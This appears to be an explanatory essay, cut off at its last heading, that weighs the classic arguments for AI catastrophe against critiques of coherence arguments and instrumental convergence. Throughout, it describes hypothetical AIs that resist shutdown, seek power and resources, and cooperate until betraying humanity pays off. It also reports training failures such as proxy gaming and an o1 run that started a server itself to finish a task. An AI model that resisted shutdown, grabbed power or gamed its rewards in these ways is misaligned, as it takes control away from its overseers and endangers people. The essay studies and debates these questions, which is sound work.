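# Critiques of the classic arguments for AI catastrophe: are advanced systems one kind of agent, and are tasks such as science all alike?

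## The classic arguments and the two claims under dispute

The conclusion of the classic arguments for AI catastrophe is that a machine much more capable than humans would take power away from humanity, and might well kill everyone, unless its builders took extraordinary care. Three people developed the arguments between about 2000 and 2014: Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. People at MIRI have restated them several times since. The latest full version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

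Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, listed six arguments for worrying about AI that a person could accept or reject separately, among them deliberate misuse and an economic competition that leaves machines in control of most resources. He labelled the original argument "Maximisers are dangerous" and described it as the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field. Critics complain that this argument treats very different systems as one kind of agent, and very different tasks, above all scientific research, as one kind of work. The authors who made the argument did not all claim the same thing, so the complaint is hard to judge without knowing what each one claimed.

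### The argument in six steps

There is no canonical version with premises and a conclusion. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for one, Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, wrote one up, but warned that people's real reasons are many separate pieces of evidence and not a crisp deduction. With that caution, the shared core comes to this:

1. Capability: developers will sooner or later build AI systems that are much better than humans at predicting, planning and inventing.
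2. Goals: those systems will be agents, meaning that each selects its actions by their expected effect on some outcome it pursues.
3. Orthogonality: high capability can go with almost any final goal, so making a system smarter does not make its goals humane, and nobody knows how to supply humane ones reliably.
4. Convergent means: survival, resources and a few other things help with almost any final goal, so the system will pursue them.
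5. Conflict: humans can switch the system off, and they use resources that it could use, so a system that places no value on human welfare has a reason to remove them.
6. Loss of control: a system capable enough to work this out will also be capable enough to succeed.

### Capability and goals

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used it to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares divide these abilities into prediction and steering, by which they mean planning and acting towards an outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that there is essentially one right way to grade prediction, which is by the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. Good predictors therefore come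 to agree with each other. Steering also depends on which outcome is chosen, so two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, lists the book's reasons for expecting machines that do both far better than people: companies are trying to build them and stand to make money, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents it. The argument may not require superhuman intelligence, though. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the systems need only be good at tasks useful for gaining power. Large numbers of cooperating copies might gain power without superhuman intelligence, or people might hand it over because the systems are useful.

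Much of the dispute starts with the step from intelligence to having goals, which Omohundro made by definition. In a March 2008 talk at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, later published as a transcript (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He said he did not care whether it ran on neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

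In *Consequentialist cognition*, Yudkowsky spelled out what the definition assumes. He uses "consequentialist reasoning" to mean choosing actions or thoughts by their predicted consequences, which is unrelated to the moral theory of consequentialism. His example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. To infer that it would improve its own intelligence, we must assume that it can forecast what happens if it does and if it doesn't, that it predicts more paperclips if it does, that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and that it outputs the action it predicts will lead to the most. A chess program that searches ahead already does all of this, but only within chess. Humans do it across domains. A person might choose a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and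 fetch milk from the supermarket. Yudkowsky thinks this ability to reason across domains makes a reasoner powerful enough to be dangerous.

Real systems need not fit a definition, so Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect that they will. Omohundro's coherence argument is that a system which avoids certain losses must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on training. A chess engine learns to protect its queen because doing so tends to win games, and they generalise from this in a line that Kraus quotes: "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that "want" here means that the AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

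They also cite OpenAI's model o1, which was given the task of retrieving files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had mistakenly never started one of the servers. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), o1 found an open port, started the server itself and finished the job. People had set o1 this task, so the example doesn't show whether a system would be as persistent about an aim nobody gave it. Bales and colleagues remark that the general assumption that AI systems will have goals may deserve more scrutiny than it has had.

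### Any goal, the same means

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The classic authors thought that machines could have almost any final goal. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a map of all possible minds. Humans, who share one brain architecture, occupy a tiny dot on it. "AI" covers nearly all the rest, so two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He also argued from the number of possible minds. There are about two to the trillionth power minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true.

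Bostrom opens his paper with the same picture and draws from it the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows small exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold very complex motivations, and a mind that urgently desired to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. One objection is that a truly intelligent being would see what is worth wanting. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends, which a being might have in full while lacking whatever else "reason" involves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who plans carefully for all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

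The thesis is about what is possible and does not by itself show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom added that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one with humane values. Yudkowsky and Soares add an argument based on how developers now build AI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Evolution similarly selected for humans who liked the taste of sugar because sugar provided energy. In AI Frontiers' retelling, humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An AI trained to please people might likewise end up valuing something that resembled their welfare only under training conditions.

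The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal and so will be widely pursued. It is meant to make prediction possible even if a system's goals could be anything. Omohundro made the argument first, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being turned off, because it could then play no more chess. It would try to take more computing power to improve its chess, and would have no particular reason to mind who gets hurt. It would treat any barriers its designers put in the way as further problems to solve. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies drives and said that they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

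Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel. Most people reliably file their tax returns, but no one would say they have a drive to do so. Bostrom kept the underlying idea, named it in 2012 and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also sorted the convergent means into five kinds, each with qualifications that later summaries often omit.

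| Means | Why it helps with almost any final goal | Where Bostrom says the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself need not care about any one copy |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with the same goal will serve it | An agent may change its goal to make a promise believable or to save storage |
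| Better thinking | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | It costs time and effort, and good advice from others may do instead |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | The gains may not cover the cost of developing and learning to use it |
| Resources | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose | Rivals of similar power may hold them already |

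A modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares still make this part of the case in much the same way. The supplement's *Instrumental Convergence* argues that a superintelligence with no instinct for self-preservation would still act to survive, because otherwise it would probably fail to achieve its goals, whatever they were.

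### From means to catastrophe

Agents with different goals can seek the same useful means without causing a disaster, as people want money for all sorts of purposes and mostly don't kill for it. Bensinger says explicitly that the argument needs a stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic instrumental convergence, that a wide variety of ends favour killing all humans, given the opportunity. He thinks they do because humans are potential threats and are also made of, and consume, resources with other uses. Most goals that give no weight to human welfare would then favour taking a sufficiently easy and reliable chance to kill humanity. Bostrom had already made the same point with his pi-calculating machine, which might cooperate for years but would change its conduct at once if it ever came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

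In the classic arguments, the AI causes catastrophe without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to people clearing orangutans' forests without bearing the animals any ill will. They argue that we can predict an AI would defeat humans without knowing how, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security, monitoring and rival AI systems could all hinder such an AI. Most versions of the argument also assume that one system pulls ahead too quickly for anyone to correct it.

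Bensinger's narrower version concerns STEM-level AGI, his term for AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at about human level. He thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of inventing it. His choice of science as the threshold makes research central to an argument that began with examples of chess robots and paperclips.

### The two claims

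The claim about systems is that any AI advanced enough to matter will by default be an agent, whatever its design, so one analysis of how agents behave covers them all. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer and one of the main critics, disputes this. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he writes that studies of superintelligence have typically treated AI as a mind inside a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

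The claim about tasks is that hard intellectual work, especially original research, requires the same general ability to search strategically for whatever thoughts and actions lead to a result. An AI that could do this work would therefore have that ability, and with it a tendency to pursue outcomes.

Omohundro came closest to asserting the claim about systems outright. He said in a 2008 talk that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would "converge on a particular architecture", and the abstract of his paper attributes the drives to advanced systems "of any design". He thought systems would start in many forms and converge as they examined themselves, removed their own irrationalities and wrote down their goals as explicit utility functions. They would come to make decisions in similar ways but could still have any goals.

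Yudkowsky's map seems at first to support the opposite view. He called it a trick question to ask what AIs will do, because AIs do not form a natural class. He still predicted what nearly all of them would do, but the prediction is conditional. In *Consequentialist cognition*, he says that reasoning about convergent strategies generally relies on the system being a consequentialist, or at least behaving like one, as natural selection does when it "designs" a spider that builds webs. In the supplement to the later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares keep both this condition and the variety of AIs by comparing intelligences to engines. A rocket, an electric motor and a hamster wheel are alike in the work they do but have almost nothing in common inside, and the same is true of the stock market, Stockfish and a human brain.

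Bostrom was the most careful of the three. He limited his convergence thesis to agents and claimed that "many" of them are likely to pursue the convergent means. He doubted that a system has any strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, so he expected much less consistency than Omohundro did. He thought a population of advanced programs that swapped memories and skills might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. He conceded that where several superintelligences might exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. Both he and Yudkowsky held that minds and goals vary enormously, but that the pursuit of goals has a common structure, which leads to common means.

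The claim about tasks came later and is mostly MIRI's. Neither Omohundro's talk nor Bostrom's 2012 paper argues that research takes one special kind of thinking. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) had earlier described general intelligence as a supersystem of interdependent processes, each specialised internally. In *Consequentialist cognition* he says only that "we might worry" that optimising anything hard enough produces consequentialist reasoning somewhere inside. Bensinger argues much more firmly that science takes relentless focus on the few questions that bear on the problem, and that a system that is strategic about its own thoughts will be hard to keep from being strategic about the world. He adds that evolution selected human ancestors for avoiding poisonous berries and winning allies, never for astrophysics, yet the general, goal-directed brains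 that resulted could do astrophysics. Humans are the only known case of this, so their example shows one route to science without ruling out others. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related argument that predicting the physical world well sometimes requires designing an experiment, noticing halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and changing the plan.

### What having goals does not require

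Bensinger denies that the classic arguments require a single unified mind with one fixed purpose and a list of instructions for achieving it, which is what much of the criticism has in mind. A system can have goals in his sense, he writes, without being humanlike or conscious, without a model of itself, and without a separate component that stores the goal. It can have several goals, its parts can work against each other, and its goals can drift over time. A goal may concern the system's own mind rather than the physical world, and it may emerge from the interaction of several systems, with humans carrying messages between them. The system also doesn't need a body or any power to act. It is enough that it produces text or that a programmer reads results out of its internals.

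All that remains is that the system steers towards outcomes. Bensinger contrasts such a system with the sphex, a wasp whose reflexes run the same way regardless of the outcome.

Under this definition, an AI can have goals even if it consists of many parts or has mixed and shifting aims. But the wider definition also leaves more to prove. Bostrom derived self-preservation by supposing an agent with a final goal that extends into the future, and he derived goal protection from the fact that a later self with the same goal would act to achieve it. It is not obvious that either derivation applies to a loose network of programs with unstable and conflicting aims, which Bensinger counts as having goals. Bensinger answers that the danger does not depend on the word "goal". He says that any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state tends to be dangerous, whatever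 produced it.

The claim about systems supports step 2, the step to goals. It also determines which systems step 4 applies to, since the convergent means follow only for systems that pursue outcomes. The claim about tasks supports step 2 as well. Suppose a laboratory wants only a machine that does physics, not an agent. If research needs outcome-directed thinking, the laboratory will get something close to an agent anyway. And if one ability underlies all the hard sciences, the same machine will be able to learn weapons design and computer intrusion, which is a large part of what step 6 requires. Step 3 depends on neither claim.

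## Whether rational choice forces every capable system into one form

If Omohundro's coherence argument works, capable systems of every design will end up maximising expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an action has a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 2, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

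Yudkowsky opens *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on the reference site Arbital, by asking why an AI would care that the expected utility formalism is academically popular and in all the textbooks. He answers that it need not care about the formalism. If the AI simply avoids throwing away what it wants, its decisions should fit the formalism anyway.

### The theorem and its four conditions

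The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. An agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out along these lines:

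| Condition | What must hold for any lotteries X, Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p between 0 and 1 |
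| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z |

An example shows how the conditions produce a utility function. Suppose the best thing an agent could get is a car, the worst is nothing, and a bicycle lies in between. Give the car a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Some gamble between the car and nothing will be as good to the agent as a certain bicycle. If that gamble has a 40% chance of the car, the bicycle's utility is 0.4. Independence lets us replace the bicycle with this gamble in any lottery, so a 50% chance of a bicycle is as good as a 20% chance of the car. We can convert every lottery into a chance of the car in this way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher one.

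The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent fitting neither is worse off. The coherence argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that violating the theorem's conditions harms an agent.

### Three dollars for nothing

The usual argument that rational choice forces every capable system into one form is the money pump. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has A and 10 dollars, and it will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The system accepts all three trades. It now has A again, but only 7 dollars.

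This argument is a bit hasty, because the system took each offer without looking ahead. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance, and that a refusal ends the trading. It can tell that it would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 7 dollars. It would rather have C and 9 dollars, so it will refuse the second. It therefore pays only once, to swap A for C, which it prefers.

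Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accordingly sets a stricter standard for a money pump. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole problem beforehand. Gustafsson offers similar arguments for all four conditions. The one for continuity concerns an agent that will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and the same penny to escape a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without limit. These payments may be odd, but they are not a sure loss, because each one removes a risk.

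The coherence argument builds on the pumps as follows. A system that violates the conditions is open to sure losses. Sufficiently advanced systems will not accept sure losses, so they will meet the conditions and, by the theorem, behave as maximisers of expected utility. Thornley notes that writers on AI risk usually add that such maximisers will tend to look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down.

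### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 to that last addition. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the system actually takes after a given history of the world, and 0 to any other action. The system scores 1 at every step, so it maximises this function. Even a robot whose motors run off a random number generator maximises expected utility in this sense, though there is no reason to expect it to try to take over the world.

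The same trick can make a money-pumped system's behaviour count as rational. Perhaps the system wanted to own A, then C, then B, then A again, and thought 3 dollars was a fair price for that sequence. Katja Grace (2021) gives a more ordinary example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't pumped her, because she wanted the trip.

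We can call the circle of trades a loss only if we assume that the system cares about nothing but what it ends up with. That is a natural assumption about a trader, but making it about AI systems in general is circular, because the argument was meant to show that they will care about outcomes. Shah still thought people would probably build goal-directed AI, but because they want things done, not because the theorem implies it. He seems to be right that the theorem doesn't imply it, and several defenders of the case for AI risk have granted this.

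### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. He reviewed the results that writers on AI had cited as coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent must either behave as a maximiser of expected utility or risk a sure loss. Most of them, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern beliefs and imply nothing about what an agent should want. For example, a person who thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely will pay 60 cents for a dollar bet on each, and will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in certain circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out to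 derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities but skipped over completeness and continuity.

That leaves the money pumps, which are arguments that rest on assumptions, not theorems. Completeness matters here because an agent without it cannot be an expected utility maximiser, and because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that a slight improvement to one of them doesn't settle. Someone offered two identical pots of 10 dollars is indifferent between them, and will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it. Completeness can look trivial because an agent with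 such a gap still has to do something when faced with the two options.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. It starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers it the album for both, and since the agent has no preference either way, it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. Again the agent has no preference and may accept, which would leave it with the egg but without the dollar.

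The agent may accept the trade, but it doesn't have to, and it can avoid a loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent will not take the egg alone, so it keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, and since it never preferred the egg to the album, the rule has not made it act against any preference.

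Even in more complicated cases, the rule cannot force the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gave up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because B is worse than A, and leaves only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A, so an agent that could see ahead would never have given up A. An agent that lacks the knowledge or the foresight may still be forced to act against a preference, but then we can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

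One reply is that the rule effectively makes the agent a maximiser. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it treats the album as worth at least as much as both, and an observer could write down a utility function that fits its choices. This is true of a single run of trades. But the agent could just as easily have made the opposite choice at the start, and it might do so if it met the same offers in a fresh situation. A small bribe would not have settled that first choice, whereas it always settles the choice of a maximiser that is indifferent between its options.

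Thornley's argument therefore refutes the strong claim that rationality forces every capable system into one form. But how reassuring this is depends largely on where the gaps in a system's preferences are, since a system with a gap between eggs and albums could still firmly prefer to stay switched on.

Some researchers would like to build preference gaps into AI systems on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers an AI that assists a person with several competing utilities, and argues that we must abandon completeness and let payoffs be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. It also criticises developers for collecting alignment data by making people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. If that is right, current practice may be training gaps out of models without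 a money-pump argument to show that gaps are a defect. Researchers can measure how consistent models have become, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does by eliciting the preferences of language models.

### Who would work the pump?

Bales, writing separately from his two co-authors, doubts that advanced systems would avoid money pumps, even if all the money-pump arguments were sound. A system loses nothing to a money pump until someone operates it. That person has to know the system's preferences, want to profit from them and have the goods to trade. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, a trader who owns none can do nothing. A swindler would also have easier methods. People lose money to liars and to investors who understand the market better, and consistent preferences protect them from neither. A developer with limited time might therefore do better to teach the system finance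 than to make its preferences consistent.

Bales also thinks that consistency takes a lot of computation. Calculating expected utilities over finely described states of the world is computationally intractable, so a real system can at best approximate them. It is also unclear whether an inconsistent system would choose to become consistent. If the earlier system, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, built a successor with the last preference reversed, the successor would pay to exchange C for A. The original system would consider that exchange a change for the worse.

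His most convincing example is company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so its preferences form a cycle even though each member's are consistent. Many boards still vote by majority even though companies compete hard. Presumably the cycles seldom do much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

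All this counts against the idea that capable systems will be generally immune to exploitation. But a system with cyclic preferences can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting it. A warehouse program that prefers depot A to depot B, B to C, and C to A would keep sending the same crate around all three, burning fuel. Bales's examples do show that the size and frequency of the waste matter. He accepts the weaker conclusion that the effort that goes into making AI capable will push it closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise have been, mostly in the situations it is likely to meet.

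### Waste as a pressure towards consistency

The best reply to Shah rests on waste of this sort, and it comes from Grace, who is otherwise a critic of the case for catastrophe. She says the dispute has been about logical implication when it should have been about probability. No theorem rules out the twitching robot, but the argument only has to show that it is less likely than something more purposeful.

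She also denies that a system is consistent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Imagine an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It agrees to pay 7 for one that includes morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. It now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership with morning classes the owner can't attend. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes talking to salespeople. But if it prefers its owner to have more money and a better membership, and weighs the two differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the program and its makers then have a reason to change it, and a rival product that wastes less has an advantage.

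Grace expects such repairs to make a system less conflicted but otherwise leave it much as it was. A program that valued a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. It will also get more done. A conflicted system is like a car whose two drivers want to go to different places and keep changing seats, so it makes little progress towards either. She therefore thinks pressure towards consistency is usually pressure towards goal-directedness, in the ordinary sense that Shah had in mind.

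She acknowledges that this settles little: "We don't know how strong such forces are". Humans have been under them for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent. For example, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. This violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from both. Economists call this the Allais paradox, and explaining it to people does not reliably change their choices. Computers may be easier to correct than brains, so the human record is a weak guide to how quickly AI systems would become consistent.

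A system that tries to become more consistent also does not always succeed. Grace later gave the example of a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

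More recent versions of the reply appeal to training. If developers reward a system for results, strategies that keep undoing their own progress score badly, and so do preferences that lead to such strategies. Long tasks require more consistency, since a system that changes its mind every few minutes about what it is doing will not finish a month's work. Training on results therefore supplies the assumption that Shah found missing, a reason for the system to care about outcomes. The argument is good, but it covers systems that developers train on the results of long tasks, while Omohundro's claim was about capable systems "of any design". It also supports consistency most directly within a single task. A system might pursue every job single-mindedly and have no aim of its own that lasts from one job to the next.

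### From thermostats to corporations

The classic arguments rely heavily on the term "goal-directed", which Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues covers very different things. Her scale starts with a thermostat, then a cleverer one that might also open and shut the windows. A system far along the scale keeps one room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. That system resembles a utility maximiser, and fear of it is understandable. But no physical computer can maximise exactly, so every real system, people included, falls short of this to some degree.

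Grace thinks there may be a large class of useful systems, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, that fall well short of ideal goal-directedness. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. A designer could choose the reflexes so that the house reliably ends up tidy. The robot would not look for strange new ways to tidy houses, and it would be under no pressure to become more consistent, because none of its reflexes leads it to think about itself. Bensinger lists things that a system does not need in order to have goals. His sense of the word covers much of the scale of goal-directedness, but a system can have goals in that sense and still pass up most opportunities to pursue them.

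Buyers want systems that can take an objective and work out the steps, which favours more agency. But they don't want nasty surprises, so the more dangerous strict maximisers are, the more reason buyers have to choose something milder. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on outsiders, but sees no reason to think it will be a very high degree. In one of her scenarios, demand was mostly for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and pursue nothing in the world. That scenario looks dated, because developers have since competed to build systems that can carry out longer and longer tasks. Her more general complaint, which has held up better, is that nobody knows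 how strong the forces pushing systems along the scale of agency are, or how far along it the danger begins.

She then tests the whole case by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations behave in goal-directed ways and have economic reasons to do so. Their goals differ from human goals, and we know of no procedure for giving them exactly the goals we want. A company that pursues only revenue could serve its customers for years before it had enough influence to do serious harm. Together, corporations can do far more than any individual, and they seek power. By the logic of the original argument, they should take control of the future from humans, but instead they cause problems that people mostly contain.

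One response is that corporations differ from AI systems because they consist of people, who can refuse to go along with a plan, or because they may not be clever or consistent enough. Grace accepts that any of these might be the explanation, but says the original argument then has to include it, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. Defenders can do that, since an AI system need not depend on human staff, could think faster than any board, and could copy itself. But these are differences in capability and in dependence on people, so a defender who relies on them is no longer relying on the coherence argument.

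## Whether different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour

Even if capable systems do become consistent enough to pursue goals, those goals could be almost anything. In the classic argument, instrumental convergence is the reason they would still behave alike. A system whose goal is to compute more digits of pi and one whose goal is to win at chess both need electricity and computing power, so we could predict a good deal about both without knowing either goal.

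More recent authors usually combine Bostrom's five convergent means into a single one, power. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2021 report on power-seeking AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, holds that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns the period up to 2070, and he makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out roughly like this:

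1. Possibility: people will be able to build powerful AI agents, and to afford them.
2. Incentives: they will have strong reasons to do so.
3. Alignment difficulty: aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
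6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Convergence directly supports premise 4, because if power helps with almost any goal, a misaligned agent has a reason to seek it. It also supports premise 3, because if power helps with nearly every useful goal, developers can't solve the problem just by picking a different one.

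### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of convergence tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. When Bostrom states the convergence thesis, he infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in a single sentence, using the word "implying".

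Even if something would help people achieve their goals, they may not pursue it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not going to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

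A defender could say that a superintelligence could gain power with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer is only partly convincing. A more capable system would presumably need less time and run less risk of failure, whatever it wanted. But greater capability wouldn't remove the drawbacks that depend on what an agent wants, such as the one that keeps Thorstad out of the bank.

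Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still. Most people seek some money and influence, few will seriously harm others to get them, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because we would fail, but also because most of us find the prospect unappealing. Premises 5 and 6 depend on this strongest claim, since an AI that wanted only a modest amount of power would not disempower humanity to get it.

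### Misaligned by how much?

An AI might not share Thorstad's scruples. The usual reason for expecting this is that developers will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment.

He objects that the first half is obvious only if "misaligned" means something mild, while the second half follows only if it means something extreme. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but to be dangerous in the way the argument requires, a system would have to give far too little weight to humanity's loss of power, or care about something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss.

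Defenders do have evidence that training goes wrong. Developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns the stand-in. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Goals that worked in training can also fail in new situations. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a similar mistake by a superintelligence. Asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials.

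Thorstad replies that the real examples come from very simple systems, while language models learn from text about nearly everything people know. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would infect all humans with tumours. The answer was no, with the explanation that its aim was to save lives without causing needless harm.

This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can say what a decent person would say, and a confidence trickster can do that too. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which cooperates until it has a better option, would give the same answer. But Thorstad is right that the tomatoes and keys don't show nearly the required degree of misalignment. Someone who expects that degree of misalignment has to argue for it separately, because convergence is only a claim about what an agent would do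 once it had such goals.

### Three end states out of four

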